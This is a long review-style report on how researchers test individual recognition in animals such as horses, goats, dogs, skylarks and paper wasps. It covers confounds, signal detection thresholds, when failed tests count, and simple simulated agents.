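*Individual Recognition in Domestic Cattle (Bos taurus)* describes such a test with eight heifers of a black-and-white dairy breed. Each heifer saw photographs of two cows' heads and earned food by walking to the correct one. In training, both photographs were front views. In the transfer test, the photographs showed ten different views of the original cow and of three others, and the pair changed on every trial. To pass, a heifer had to choose correctly in at least 8 of 10 trials in each of two consecutive sessions. A heifer choosing at random would have roughly a 7%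 chance of passing within the 25 sessions allowed. All eight passed, both with cows from their own herd and with unknown cows of the same breed.

The heifers therefore did more than memorise two photographs, but they may still have been matching coat patterns without connecting the pictures to real cows. The cattle study's evidence against this is that the heifers reached the standard sooner with herd members, after an average of 3.1 sessions compared with 5.2 for unknown cows. If the pictures had been arbitrary patterns to them, familiarity with the live animals should not have helped. This argument is reasonable, but years of looking at those particular patterns may have made them easier to tell apart, even if the heifers remembered nothing else about the cows.

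Monkeys have passed a harder recognition test. Adachi and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus Monkeys See Who They Hear*, showed five male rhesus monkeys silent five-second videos of familiar monkeys, then had them choose the monkey they had just seen from photographs of five. The subjects learned to do this with more than 90% accuracy for 130 videos. They also performed well above chance, though less accurately, on new videos filmed from behind the monkeys' home cages. The experimenters rewarded every choice on these trials, so the subjects could not learn the correct answers during the test.

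Adachi and Hampton nevertheless declined to conclude that the monkeys recognised their companions in the videos. Laboratory pigeons can learn to sort pictures of cats, cars, flowers and chairs by relying on similarities among the pictures, even if they have never encountered any of these things. The monkeys could have sorted the videos in the same way. To find out whether the monkeys connected the videos with the animals they lived with, Adachi and Hampton needed a cue that had not been part of the training, so they used the companions' voices.

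### Learning something about one individual

The most direct test for individual recognition in Tibbetts and Dale's sense is to give the subject new information about one individual and see whether it then treats only that individual differently.

Territorial birds have a reason to pass such a test. Hyman (2002), in *Conditional strategies in territorial defense*, points out that tolerance between neighbours is stable only if it is mutual, so an owner should become more aggressive towards a neighbour that invades. *Good neighbour, bad neighbour* reports an experiment on male song sparrows that live beside the same neighbours all year. After a simulated intrusion by one neighbour, an owner responded more strongly to that neighbour's song than to another's. Godard (1993), in *Tit for tat among neighboring hooded warblers*, had earlier found similar retaliation in a migratory species.

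Both neighbours are familiar and belong to the same class, so neither familiarity nor class can explain the difference in the owner's responses. An owner that was just more aggressive after an intrusion would have responded more strongly to both. But the owner might still connect danger with a sound without representing the bird that makes it. Many songbirds have several songs, so a researcher could test this by simulating the intrusion with one of a neighbour's songs and then playing the owner another of that neighbour's songs. If the owner retaliated when it heard the second song, it would have to know that both belonged to the same neighbour.

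Location can also confound these tests. In an experiment that Carlson and colleagues list, female great tits were more likely to enter a neighbouring male's territory if he had beaten their own mate in a singing contest, which the researchers simulated by playback. A female might remember which male won, or only where the winning song came from. The researchers would need to move the winner to tell the difference.

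Alarm calls can also be used to test individual recognition, because listeners can learn which callers are reliable. Vervet monkeys ignored the calls of an individual that researchers had made unreliable, but habituation to that voice might explain this. Young Richardson's ground squirrels provide better evidence, because they were more vigilant after calls from individuals that researchers had made reliable than after calls from those they had made unreliable. If the squirrels heard both kinds of caller equally often, habituation to the voices alone would not produce that difference.

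Experimenters can easily mistake a dog's response to a place or a class of people for recognition of an individual. In several studies, dogs watched one person share food with a third party and another person refuse, then approached the generous person. Carballo, Freidin and colleagues (2015) review this work in *Dog's Discrimination of Human Selfish and Generous Attitudes* and report that in two of the studies the preference disappeared when the two people swapped places before the dog chose. The dogs had apparently remembered where the generosity took place. In another study, which gave the dogs more demonstrations, the preference persisted after the swap.

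Carballo and colleagues let dogs deal with the two people directly. Both people pointed to a bowl of food, but the generous one encouraged the dog and let it eat, whereas the selfish one ate the food first. When the two were of the same sex, the dogs showed no clear preference after six trials with each person, with six of eleven choosing the generous one. After six more trials with each, most dogs preferred the generous person. When one was a man and the other a woman, 12 of 16 dogs chose the generous person after only six trials with each. The dogs formed a preference sooner in this case, so they may have learned a rule about a class, such as "women share food".

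In a further study, the generous person was always a woman and the selfish one always a man. Both left the room after training. For 11 of the dogs, the same two people came back, and nine chose the generous woman. For the other 12, a new woman and a new man came in, and only five chose the woman. If the dogs had relied on sex alone, they should have preferred the new woman too. Carballo and colleagues concluded that the dogs had also learned something distinctive about each person, which they described as closer to individual recognition.

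The samples are small for that conclusion. Carballo and colleagues report a probability of 0.026 for the nine-to-two result, but this is the probability that exactly nine of eleven dogs would choose the woman by chance. Random choices would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 6.5% of the time. Comparing the two groups directly with Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 9%. The time dogs spent near each person does support their interpretation. Dogs whose trainers returned spent an average of 7.1 seconds near the generous person and 2.6 near the selfish one, while dogs that met new people divided their time almost equally.

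Swapping in another member of the same class is a good design even though this result is uncertain. It directly tests whether an animal recognises a particular woman or just a woman, and it could also be used with neighbours, mates or rivals. It does not show which features the dogs used to identify the person, which could have been just a particular smell or a pair of boots.

### Matching a voice to a body

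Leanne Proops, Karen McComb and David Reby published the best-known cross-modal test of individual recognition in 2009, using 24 domestic horses. Cross-modal matching means linking a cue from one sense, such as an individual's voice, to information from another, such as its appearance. Cognition and Culture's *Individual recognition in horses, monkeys and humans* (2009) reproduces their summary of the experiment and a debate about what it proved.

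In an experiment by Proops and colleagues, an experimenter led a herd member past a horse and out of view. A loudspeaker near where the animal had disappeared then played a call from either that animal or a different companion. The researchers measured how quickly the horse responded and how long it looked towards the call. They predicted that a horse that knew which voice belonged to which companion would react more strongly to the wrong voice, because it would violate the horse's expectation. The horses responded more quickly and looked significantly longer when the voice did not match the animal they had just seen.

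To behave in this way, a horse has to tell its companions apart by sight and by voice, and remember which voice goes with which appearance. Familiarity with the voice cannot explain the result, because both callers were companions. The location of the sound cannot explain it either, because both calls came from the same loudspeaker. The horse also could not compare the two cues directly, since a whinny does not resemble a coat or a face. In a press release from the University of Sussex (2008), Proops argued that because the companion was out of sight when the call came, the horse was probably drawing on a memory that combined several senses. Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney, who study monkeys in the wild, called the experiment the first clear demonstration that a non-human animal recognises members of its own species across the senses.

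Passing is not sufficient evidence of individual recognition, because an animal could follow the same steps with classes instead of individuals. Gouyet, Ringhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Horses cross-modally recognize women and men*, showed horses videos of a man's and a woman's face and played a recorded voice. The horses could match the voice to the face by sex. *Horses Categorize Human Emotions Cross-Modally Based on Facial Expression and Non-Verbal Vocalizations* reports that horses can also match by emotion, even when the people are strangers. A horse that saw a mare and heard a stallion could therefore notice the mismatch without recognising either. Experimenters can exclude this explanation by choosing animals of the same sex and of similar age and size.

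Pitcher, Briefer and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-modal recognition of familiar conspecifics in goats*, tested ten goats at a sanctuary in Kent. Each subject faced a same-sex pair of goats in separate pens, with a hidden loudspeaker midway between them. One goat in the pair was the subject's stablemate, with which it spent every night, and the other was a member of the same daytime herd. When the loudspeaker played a call from one of the pair, the subject looked sooner and for longer at the goat that had made the call. A preference for looking at the stablemate cannot explain this, because the subject looked more at the herd member when the call was the herd member's.

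Pitcher and colleagues then repeated the test with two herd members other than the stablemate, and the goats showed no tendency to look at the caller. So a goat that passed the first test might have known only its stablemate's voice, and looked at the other goat whenever it heard a different one. Pitcher and colleagues suggest that the goats may have reasoned by elimination in this way, which would be singular recognition but not multiple recognition.

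An even simpler explanation is that the goats matched the more familiar voice to the more familiar body. A stablemate looks and sounds more familiar than another herd member, so a goat could do this without having learned which voice belonged to which goat. This would also explain why the goats failed when neither animal was a stablemate, since the two were about equally familiar.

Two tests of whether horses recognise people show how to remove this problem. Scientific American's *Horse Hearers Know Who's Talking* describes research by Proops and McComb in which 32 horses faced a familiar trainer and a stranger. When they heard the trainer's voice, they looked almost exclusively at the trainer. When they heard the stranger's voice, they were about equally likely to look at either person. A horse could do this just by connecting a familiar voice with a familiar-looking person. In a second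 test, the horses knew all the people, and they still looked faster and for longer at the one whose voice they heard. Matching a voice to one of several equally familiar people is therefore much stronger evidence of individual recognition than matching it to a familiar person among strangers or less familiar people.

In the horses' herd test, a longer look at a mismatch counted as a pass, while in the goat test, a longer look at a match did. Either direction can count because an animal that made no connection between voices and bodies would not systematically look longer at one or the other. The direction matters mainly for the statistics, since researchers who do not choose it beforehand have two chances of finding a pass by luck.

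The rhesus monkeys provide a different kind of evidence, because Adachi and Hampton measured errors instead of looking behaviour. The monkeys watched a silent video of a monkey and, after an interval, chose among five photographs. Adachi and Hampton first lengthened the interval until the subjects chose correctly only about 60% of the time. They then played a voice during it, which belonged either to the monkey in the video or to a different familiar monkey. When the voice belonged to a different monkey, the subjects' errors shifted towards that monkey's photograph. Their training had not involved sound, so they must have learned the connection between voice and appearance from living with those monkeys. A simple distinction between familiar and unfamiliar animals could not explain the result, because all five photographs showed familiar monkeys. The main weakness is that only two monkeys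 took the test, because the other three did not grow accustomed to the soundproof booth.

Pitcher and colleagues also cite evidence that ring-tailed lemurs connect the calls and scents of particular individuals. Lemurs leave scent marks that others may find after the animal has gone, so they often encounter the two cues at different places and times. Horses, by contrast, can often watch each other whinny. Bottlenose dolphins identify themselves with signature whistles, and Carlson and colleagues list work in which dolphins responded to these whistles even after researchers had removed the characteristics of the whistler's voice. This suggests that the pattern of the whistle carries the identity, much as a name does whoever says it. However, the dolphins were responding to sound alone, so the result is not an example of cross-modal matching.

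### Is a learned pairing enough?

The psychologist Gergely Csibra raised a more basic objection in the discussion at Cognition and Culture. A horse might have learned that a certain appearance and a certain sound go together, just as it might learn that a certain bucket rattles. It would then notice when the wrong sound followed the appearance. Csibra wrote that humans also think of an individual as unique, and so unable to be in two places at once. A program with a two-column table of appearances and calls would pass the horses' test, even though nothing in the table would represent each individual as unique.

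To tell the difference, Csibra proposed leading a horse past the subject in one direction and then playing that horse's call from the opposite direction. The voice and appearance would match, so a horse that had learned only to pair them should not be surprised, but one that understood that its companion had gone the other way should be. Csibra accepted that horses might pass such a test but doubted that they had already done so.

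The meerkats that reacted to one group member's calls from two locations come close to passing this test. But they heard both calls and saw no caller, so they may have tracked a voice without connecting it to a body. The horses connected a voice with a body, but nobody tested whether they tracked its location. Showing both abilities in one species would require an experiment like Csibra's.

A defender of the horse experiment can reply that the objection asks too much. Nothing about a horse's coat reveals what its voice will sound like, so any animal has to learn the connection from experience. A person who recognises a friend's voice on the telephone also relies on a learned pairing. This reply works against anyone who thinks that learning by association is incompatible with recognising individuals, but it does not answer Csibra, who asked what the association connects.

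If a horse represents its companions as continuing individuals, what it learns about a companion through one sense should affect how it responds when it perceives that companion through another. Suppose researchers make one companion's alarm calls unreliable, then let the subject see that companion run silently from something hidden. If the subject is slower to follow it than to follow other horses, it has applied what it learned from the voice to the animal it sees. This result would combine cross-modal matching with learning about one individual, and simple pairing of one sight with one sound would not explain it. A sceptic could still propose a chain of associations, in which the sight brings the voice to mind and the voice brings the false alarms to mind. But that chain would serve much of the function biologists expect of a concept of an individual, so the disagreement would again be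 about how demanding the definition should be.

The horse experiment is strong evidence of individual recognition by the less demanding definitions, as long as the companions did not belong to obviously different classes. It meets Tibbetts and Dale's definition less clearly, because a voice is both information about a particular companion and one of the characteristics that identify that companion. The experiment did not test whether the horses knew anything else about each other, such as which companion had recently bitten them.

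### A stable hierarchy is not a pass

Many social animals form a dominance hierarchy, in which each regularly defers to some group members and displaces others. Barnard and Burk argued in 1979 that a stable hierarchy does not show that the animals remember how they have fared against each companion, because animals that recognise only classes of rank can also produce one.

Suppose that six hens differ in comb size and that each defers to any hen with a larger comb than her own. In each of the 15 possible pairs, the same hen would always give way. An observer would record a stable ranking of all six, even though no hen remembers anything about any other. The cue could also be something changeable, such as a confident posture or an odour that varies with rank.

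Rhesus monkeys seem to rely partly on such cues. Adachi and Hampton describe earlier work in which monkeys learned to select the dominant animal in videos of unfamiliar monkeys, which researchers had edited to create an artificial hierarchy. The subjects learned quickly when they could see one animal dominate another. When the videos contained no such behaviour, they performed only slightly better than chance, so they had apparently remembered little about each monkey's rank.

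Replacing an individual with another of the same class works here as it did with the dogs. Carballo and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of male hamsters met three times, each time until one fled or submitted. The losers later recognised the winner's odour and distinguished it from those of other dominant males. A hamster that recognised only dominance would have treated all these odours alike. This is much better evidence of individual recognition than a hierarchy is, even though it concerns a single relationship between two animals.

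The pattern of dominance relationships can occasionally help too. If A consistently displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A, no single scale of comb size or confidence can explain all three outcomes. The animals might remember each other, or they might have fought in different places and each won where it felt at home. Researchers would have to move the animals and test the same pairs again to distinguish these explanations.

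Baboons can also notice when others' relationships change. In an experiment listed by Carlson and colleagues, they paid more attention to recordings in which a dominant animal appeared to submit to a subordinate than to recordings of a normal conflict. A baboon that had only sorted the group's voices into "high rank" and "low rank" could have noticed the reversal without recognising individuals. This explanation would be much less plausible if the baboon noticed reversals between every pair of neighbours in the hierarchy, because it would need a separate rank for each voice.

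## Why failing a test does not show that the capacity is absent

A behaviour is necessary for a capacity only if every animal with the capacity shows it in the test. Several animals in the table compiled by Carlson and colleagues suggest that the usual recognition tests don't meet this condition. Razorbill fathers responded more to their own chick's calls than to a strange chick's, while mothers responded to both alike. Skylarks were less aggressive towards neighbours than towards strangers, but only at certain times of year. Winter wrens also responded differently to the two only at certain times, but they responded more strongly to neighbours, the reverse of the usual pattern.

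### Missing or unused

Both razorbill parents feed the chick at the nest, but only the father goes with it when it leaves for the sea. He may have to find it by voice among other young birds, which the mother never has to do. If she does not respond to its calls in a test, she might be unable to recognise them, or she might recognise them and have no reason to respond.

The mothers did respond to loudspeakers. Some moved towards recordings of their mates and none towards recordings of other males, although with about ten females the difference could have been chance. Mothers also often turned towards the loudspeaker when it played chick calls, whichever chick was calling. A habituation test could use this response by playing a mother her own chick's calls until she stopped turning, then playing a strange chick's. If she turned again, she could at least hear the difference.

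Skylarks treat neighbours and strangers differently for less of the breeding season than the table suggests. Briefer, Rybak and Aubin (2008), in *When to be a dear enemy*, played songs to territory owners at three points in the season. Owners responded less aggressively to neighbours than to strangers only in the middle, when territories were stable. They responded to both alike at the start, while birds were settling and pairing, and at the end, when newly independent young crowded the area.

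These two failures may have different causes. By the end of the season, owners have had months to learn their neighbours' songs and are unlikely to have forgotten them since mid-season. At the start, some neighbours may be newcomers, so an owner could have the capacity to recognise neighbours without yet having learned their songs. Skylarks tend to return to the same place each year, so a researcher could check this by comparing an owner's responses to returning and new neighbours.

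It is also unclear which capacity the skylarks are not using when they fail the neighbour test. Briefer, Rybak and Aubin (2011), in *Microdialect and Group Signature in the Song of the Skylark Alauda arvensis*, found that two neighbours shared an average of about 59 song phrases, while two strangers shared fewer than one. They replaced 20 to 30% of a stranger's song with phrases that the local birds shared, then played the result to 15 males, who responded much as they did to a real neighbour and less strongly than to the unaltered stranger. A skylark can therefore pass the neighbour test by recognising phrases that local birds share, which is class-level recognition. If that is all it does in mid-season, its failure at other times is not evidence for or against individual recognition.

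In another experiment, skylarks failed a test in a way that suggests they know more than an accent. In *Response to displaced neighbours* (2009), Briefer, Aubin and Rybak found that territory owners responded less aggressively to a neighbour's song than to a stranger's when both came from the boundary with that neighbour, but responded similarly to both from the opposite boundary. Owners relying on accent alone should have been less aggressive to the neighbour in both places. The researchers concluded that skylarks associate their neighbours' songs with particular locations.

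The wrens would fail any test that required a stronger response to strangers. Courvoisier, Camacho-Schlenker and Aubin (2014), in *When neighbours are not 'dear enemies'*, found that males responded more strongly to neighbours than to strangers at the beginning of the breeding season, and equally to both afterwards. The early result is enough to show discrimination, because a bird that could not tell the songs apart could not respond more strongly to one group's songs. Later in the season the males had heard their neighbours for longer, so they could presumably still tell them from strangers.

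Opposite preferences can also cancel out. If half the males in a population respond more to neighbours and half respond more to strangers, the average difference is zero even though every male discriminates. Researchers can detect this by testing each male several times and checking whether his preference is consistent.

### How a threshold hides an ability

Signal detection theory is a set of statistical methods for separating how well an observer can tell two things apart from how readily it acts on the difference. Reeve's model of acceptance thresholds applies this theory, according to *Signal detection, acceptance thresholds and the evolution of animal recognition systems* (Suarez, Scharf and colleagues, 2020).

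Suppose that a resident bird gives each song it hears a mismatch score. Neighbours' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Strangers' scores have the same spread but a mean of 2. The resident attacks whenever the score exceeds its threshold, *t*. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*, then:

P(attack | neighbour) = 1 − Φ(*t*)

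P(attack | stranger) = 1 − Φ(*t* − 2)

| Threshold | Strangers attacked | Neighbours attacked | Expected attacks in 20 trials with each |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 20 and 20 |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 17 and 3 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.1% | 3 and 0 |
| 5 | 0.1% | Almost 0% | 0 and 0 |

The resident can tell the two groups apart equally well in every row, because the average scores are always two standard deviations apart. Signal detection theorists call this distance *d*′. An experimenter can calculate it by converting each attack rate into standard deviations and subtracting one from the other. At a threshold of 1, the result is 1 − (−1) = 2. At a threshold of 3, it is −1 − (−3) = 2.

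At a threshold of 5, a test with 20 strangers would produce no attacks 97% of the time, so there would usually be no data for the calculation. The experimenter would need about 740 strangers, on average, to see one attack. Even at a threshold of 3, an experiment with 20 trials of each kind would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five.

The theory also says when so high a threshold would make sense. Let *R* be how often neighbours appear multiplied by the cost of attacking one, divided by how often strangers appear multiplied by the cost of ignoring one. The threshold that minimises the total cost of mistakes is:

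*t* = *d*′/2 + ln(*R*)/*d*′

With *d*′ = 2 and equal stakes (*R* = 1), the best threshold is 1. A threshold of 3 is best only if *R* is about 55, and a threshold of 5 only if it is about 3,000. A high threshold can therefore explain why such a perceptive bird tolerates everyone only if the stakes are very unequal. This explanation is more plausible when individuals are hard to tell apart. If the two averages were one standard deviation apart, an *R* of 55 would put the best threshold at about 4.5, and the bird would attack only 0.02% of strangers.

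Real animals shift their thresholds as conditions change. Liebert and Starks describe honeybee guards that became more tolerant of bees from other colonies as nectar grew plentiful and robbery declined, until they let all bees in. Paper wasps were more aggressive when there were signs that their nest was near. A female moorhen that has not begun to lay destroys any egg she finds in her nest, since none can be hers. An experimenter who tested the guards only when nectar was plentiful, or the moorhen only before she began to lay, would see no discrimination.

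Two animals that recognise each other can also have different thresholds for responding. Northern fur seal mothers and pups know each other's voices, but pups respond to the wrong adult more often than mothers respond to the wrong pup. Liebert and Starks attribute this to the different consequences of a mistake. A mother that feeds a strange pup wastes milk, while a pup that misses its mother may starve.

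Even within one animal, some responses take more provocation than others. In *Neighbour–stranger call discrimination in a nocturnal rail species, the Corncrake Crex crex*, Budka and Osiejuk (2013) played recordings of neighbours and strangers to 43 male corncrakes at night. Like the African wood doves, the males distinguished neighbours from strangers in their approaches but not in their calling. They also attacked strangers more often than neighbours. Budka and Osiejuk regard calling as a first line of defence. In terms of the model, calling has a low threshold that almost any rival exceeds, and attacking has a higher one. Eleven of the males approached neither recording, so an observer who scored only approaches could not tell whether those birds distinguished the two.

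### Wasps with nothing to recognise

An animal can also fail because the individuals it meets look too much alike. In *The Evolution of Parent-Offspring Recognition in Swallows* (1990), Beecher adds a decision to the usual components of recognition, which are cue, perception and action. A failed test indicates that at least one of these four is missing, but it does not show which one.

Females of the American paper wasp *Polistes fuscatus* recognise one another by their highly variable faces. A closely related American species, *Polistes metricus*, has nearly uniform markings and had shown no evidence of individual recognition. Sheehan, Straub and Tibbetts asked in *How Does Individual Recognition Evolve?* (2014) whether *P. metricus* would treat individuals differently if they looked different.

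They put nest-founding females that had never met into groups of four and painted their faces. Three wasps in each group received the same colour and the fourth received another, yellow in half the groups and black in the rest. Straub then counted darts, lunges, bites and other attacks in two-hour films of 19 groups, without knowing the design or the predictions. The table shows the attacks that the distinctive wasp received, in standard deviations from her group's average, in this experiment and an earlier one on *P. fuscatus*.

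| Period | *P. metricus* | *P. fuscatus* |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | 0.33 fewer | 0.33 fewer |
| Second hour | 0.07 more | 0.38 fewer |
| Both hours | 0.18 fewer | 0.43 fewer |

Distinctive *P. metricus* wasps received fewer attacks than ordinary ones, although the colour itself made no difference and they were as aggressive as the others. Sheehan and colleagues think that the other wasps learned from their first encounters with the distinctive individual and had less need to fight her again. Attacks on distinctive and ordinary wasps began at similar levels and diverged after a few minutes, which supports this explanation.

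The evidence for *P. metricus* is fairly weak. The effect was only just statistically significant in the first hour and not significant over the whole two hours. Each group also contained only one distinctive wasp, so the others could have learned how to treat the one that looked different without telling several individuals apart. Painting all four wasps differently would be a more demanding test. Still, the result makes it doubtful that *P. metricus* fails to recognise individuals in nature because its brain is incapable of it. Uniform faces may be a large part of why it fails. The species also has little use for recognition, because its females mostly start nests alone, whereas *P. fuscatus* females often start them together and compete for rank.

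### Dogs that watched the container

Sometimes the experimenter introduces the obstacle, as in the early studies that concluded that dogs lack object permanence, the ability to keep track of hidden objects. Researchers placed a reward in a movable container, carried the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. A dog that had kept track of the reward should have looked behind the screen, but the dogs tended to track the container instead.

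Voudouris and colleagues cite an experiment in which a device for moving the object made dogs do worse even in visible displacement tasks, where dogs can watch the object go to its hiding place. This is good evidence against the early conclusion that dogs cannot work out unseen movements, because such an inability cannot explain why they did worse when they could see the movement. Voudouris and colleagues compare the dogs to language models that fail at long sums partly because of how the software splits up the digits.

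### What makes an excuse legitimate

Someone who claims that an animal has a capacity can always explain a failed test by suggesting that the animal was not motivated, the recording was poor, the researchers measured the wrong response, or the species has no need to show what it knows. But if no result could count against the claim, the experiments that support it are not really tests of it either.

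Evolutionary explanations for a failed test are especially easy to invent. For years, textbooks said that herring gull parents recognised their chicks, which wander about the colony, while kittiwake parents did not because their chicks cannot leave their narrow cliff ledges and the parents had no need to recognise them. Beecher reports that this difference did not exist. In every gull species that researchers had tested adequately, parents failed to recognise their chicks in the early weeks.

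Kittiwakes were also thought to have little or no vocal recognition. *Experimental evidence of vocal recognition in young and adult black-legged kittiwakes* reports that chicks recognised their parents' voices at 20 days old, the youngest age tested, and that mates recognised each other's calls. Reasoning about what kittiwakes need could not have settled either question in advance.

Attributing a failed test to an obstacle, rather than to a missing capacity, is legitimate if two conditions are met. Researchers must be able to check for the obstacle without using the failure itself as evidence. The explanation must also predict that the animal will succeed once the obstacle is gone, so that another failure would count against the capacity.

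The explanation for the dogs' failure does well on both conditions, because researchers could show separately that the container distracted them, and the dogs did better on other measures. The explanation for the wasps easily meets the first condition, since the variation in their faces can be measured, but the painting experiment only modestly supports the second. Razorbill mothers do not care for the chick at sea, so the obstacle is real, but it is only a plausible reason for their indifference until someone finds a situation or a measure in which they do discriminate. If they also failed the habituation test, people who think they can recognise their chicks should become less confident instead of looking for another explanation.

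Defenders can also rescue the claim that an animal recognises its neighbours by weakening it to say only that the animal could learn to, which does not show that it recognises them now. Sheehan and colleagues mention that researchers have trained honeybees to tell human faces apart, but there is no reason to think that bees normally recognise individual people. The bees probably learn the faces as they learn flowers. If being trainable were enough for having a capacity, honeybees would have the capacity to recognise humans, and so would almost any animal that is good with patterns.

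### When a failure should count

Repeating a failed test adds little if the same obstacle is present every time. Suppose that 30% of capable animals never respond in a certain setting, that the other 70% pass each trial with a probability of 90%, and that incapable animals always fail. After *n* failures by one animal, the odds that it has the capacity are the original odds multiplied by:

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1ⁿ

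After one failure, the odds that the animal has the capacity are 0.37 times what they were. After twenty failures in the same setting, they are 0.30 times the original odds, so the last nineteen add little evidence. But if the animal fails once in each of three settings, and its willingness to respond is independent across them, the odds fall to 0.37³, or about 5%, of what they were. Liebert and Starks similarly recommend testing animals in several contexts, since the consequences of mistakes may differ between them.

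A failure is also more informative when a capable animal would very probably have passed. Beecher and colleagues studied three swallow species, swapping chicks between nests at about the age when they first fly, then comparing how often parents accepted foster chicks and their own. Bank swallows nest in dense colonies, where young birds often enter the wrong nest. The other two species do not usually nest in colonies.

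| Species | Foster chicks accepted | Own chicks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Bank swallow | 22% of 18 | 100% of 20 |
| Rough-winged swallow | 100% of 12 | 100% of 14 |
| Barn swallow | 42% of 36 | 58% of 41 |

Beecher concludes that only the bank swallows gave clear evidence of recognition. Their success shows that the procedure can detect it, which makes the other species' failures more meaningful. The two failures are not equally strong evidence against recognition. Rough-winged swallows accepted all twelve foster chicks, which would happen less than 5% of the time if they rejected more than 22% of such chicks. That rules out a rejection rate close to the bank swallows' 78%. Barn swallows accepted their own chicks 17 percentage points more often than foster chicks, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 points less often to 39 points more often, so the result is compatible with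 a considerable preference. These figures treat each chick as independent, although several shared a nest, so the real uncertainty is larger. The measure was also crude, because a chick counted as accepted if it was in the nest the next day, and missing chicks may have flown off on their own.

Even the rough-winged swallow result shows only what parents do at the nest. Like the ground squirrels that took in any pup at their burrow, the swallows may accept any young they find there, even if they can hear the difference between chicks. Researchers could test whether adults hear the difference by rewarding them for telling the chicks' calls apart.

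Unwillingness is a less convincing explanation for failure when the mistake seriously harms the animal. Male fireflies of the genus *Photinus* flash to females and land beside those that flash back. Predatory females of another genus, *Photuris*, imitate the reply and eat the males that come. A male that could easily distinguish the two replies would benefit greatly from avoiding the predators, so his approach is good evidence that he cannot reliably tell the replies apart. A razorbill mother's indifference to a strange chick's call is much weaker evidence of inability, because she loses little by it.

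Sheehan and colleagues report that *P. metricus* wasps had difficulty telling apart images of their own species in training experiments, but could learn to tell apart images of *P. fuscatus*. Poor eyesight, a lack of motivation or an inability to learn the task therefore cannot easily explain their difficulty. The experiments support the conclusion that *P. metricus* wasps cannot readily distinguish one another by their natural markings, but leave open whether they could do so by smell.

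## Five simple agents put through four tests

A programmer decides what a simulated animal stores about its companions, so a simulation can show which kinds of memory are enough to pass a given test. Most published simulations of individual recognition instead give agents recognition from the start and examine its effects, such as how large groups become or how much animals fight.

### How published models code recognition

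The usual method is to give every agent a label that other agents read without error, and to store memories under that label. Rios and Kraenkel, in *Do I Know You?*, simulated 1,000 agents that walked at random until they met. At a first meeting, an agent chose at random between moving closer, moving away and ignoring the other. Each meeting made the agent more likely to behave the same way the next time it met that partner. Agents remembered up to 30 encounters with each partner.

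In simulations with this memory, the number of groups rose from about 30 to about 50. Without it, the number fell below 10, and some clusters contained more than 600 agents. Rios and Kraenkel attribute the small groups to feedback, since agents that have clashed tend to stay apart.

Rios and Kraenkel describe this as an effect of individual recognition, but the agents without recognition had no memory. Agents that remembered their past encounters, but not whom they had met, might also have formed small groups. They leave class-level recognition for later work. Group size would be a poor test of recognition even in their simulated world. With or without memory, nearly all the agents ended up in one cluster when packed tightly, and no clusters formed when the agents were spread thinly.

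Other models use labels more sparingly. In *Exploring the factors underlying adaptive social plasticity in foragers*, Prasher and Hobson simulated groups in which one agent, the producer, could open a food patch for the rest. Each of the others could store one label, that of an agent it had seen feeding. They spent more time near the producer only if they could notice which agent was feeding, tended to follow it, and remembered it for a while.

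Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, treat recognition as a matter of degree. Their agents learn from fights, and an agent's preference for attacking opponent *j* is roughly:

preference = *f* × (lesson from all fights) + (1 − *f*) × (lesson from fights with *j*) + (impression of *j*'s strength)

A defeat changes the agent's preference towards every opponent equally if *f* is 1, and only towards the opponent that won if *f* is 0. Natural selection in the simulation can produce any value in between. However, the agent always identifies opponent *j* correctly.

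A model can also leave out memory altogether. Miller, Sheehan and Reeve (2020), in *Coevolution of cognitive abilities and identity signals in individual recognition systems*, define recognition as a comparison between another animal's traits and a template. In their equations, though, recognition is just a probability. Let *d* be an animal's investment in telling others apart, *v* its investment in being distinctive, and *a* the difficulty of the task. Two animals with the same investments recognise each other with probability:

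*p* = (*dv* ÷ (*dv* + *a*))²

In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, the difficulty is 0.8, the benefit of mutual recognition is 8, and each unit of investment reduces the payoff by 0.4. Solving their equations for these values shows that both investments settle at about 2.15 if they do not start too low, and that pairs then recognise each other 73% of the time. The model is useful for studying when the benefit of recognition outweighs the investment it requires. But the equation contains no template, and it would apply equally well to animals that recognise only sex or rank. Miller and colleagues mention both as possible uses of the model.

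Using a ready-made label assumes that individuals differ enough for others to tell them apart. *Signaling Individual Identity versus Quality* (Dale, Lank and Reeve, 2001) shows why that is a substantial assumption. In its model, animals are either red or yellow and do worse when a companion confuses them with another of the same colour. Rare colours have an advantage, so the population settles at half red and half yellow if neither colour has a disadvantage of its own. An animal with ten companions then shares its colour with five of them on average. Each additional trait with two equally common forms halves that number if the traits are independent, so five such traits, including colour, bring the average down to about 0.3.

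Using a label also assumes that the agent can perceive these differences and knows when two encounters are with the same individual. The male hamsters that connected different odours from one female had to learn to do so from experience. A model with labels therefore assumes much of what a recognition experiment is meant to test.

### Five agents in one territory

The following example is original to this report. A resident has one neighbour to the north and another to the south. The two have called equally often, each always from its own side, and neither has caused trouble. Every caller is an adult male of the resident's species and has a single distinctive call. The resident is one of five agents.

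| Agent | What it stores | When it responds weakly |
|---|---|---|
| L (location) | How often it hears calls from each direction | The direction is usually noisy |
| F (familiarity) | How often it has heard each call | It has heard the call often |
| C (class) | How often it has heard each class of caller | It has heard the class often |
| P (pairs) | Pairs of call and place that have proved harmless | The pair is on its list |
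| I (individual) | A record for each caller, with the places where it has been harmless and any attacks | The caller is in one of those places and has never attacked |

Agents F, P and I identify every call without error, a simplification also found in the published models. They differ in what they connect with a call. Agents P and I store almost the same facts, but P's entries are not linked, so an attack in one place affects only the entry for that place. Agent I stores everything about a caller together, so one attack changes its response to that caller everywhere.

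### The four tests

The tests are simplified versions of experiments on real animals: neighbour against stranger, a neighbour at the wrong border, habituation and recovery, and an intrusion by one neighbour. Each test starts with a fresh copy of the agent.

In T1, the experimenter plays the northern neighbour's call and a stranger's call, both from the northern border. An agent passes if it responds more strongly to the stranger. L fails because both calls come from the same direction, and C fails because both callers are adult males. F passes because it has never heard the stranger. P passes because the stranger's call is not on its list, and I passes because it has no record of the stranger.

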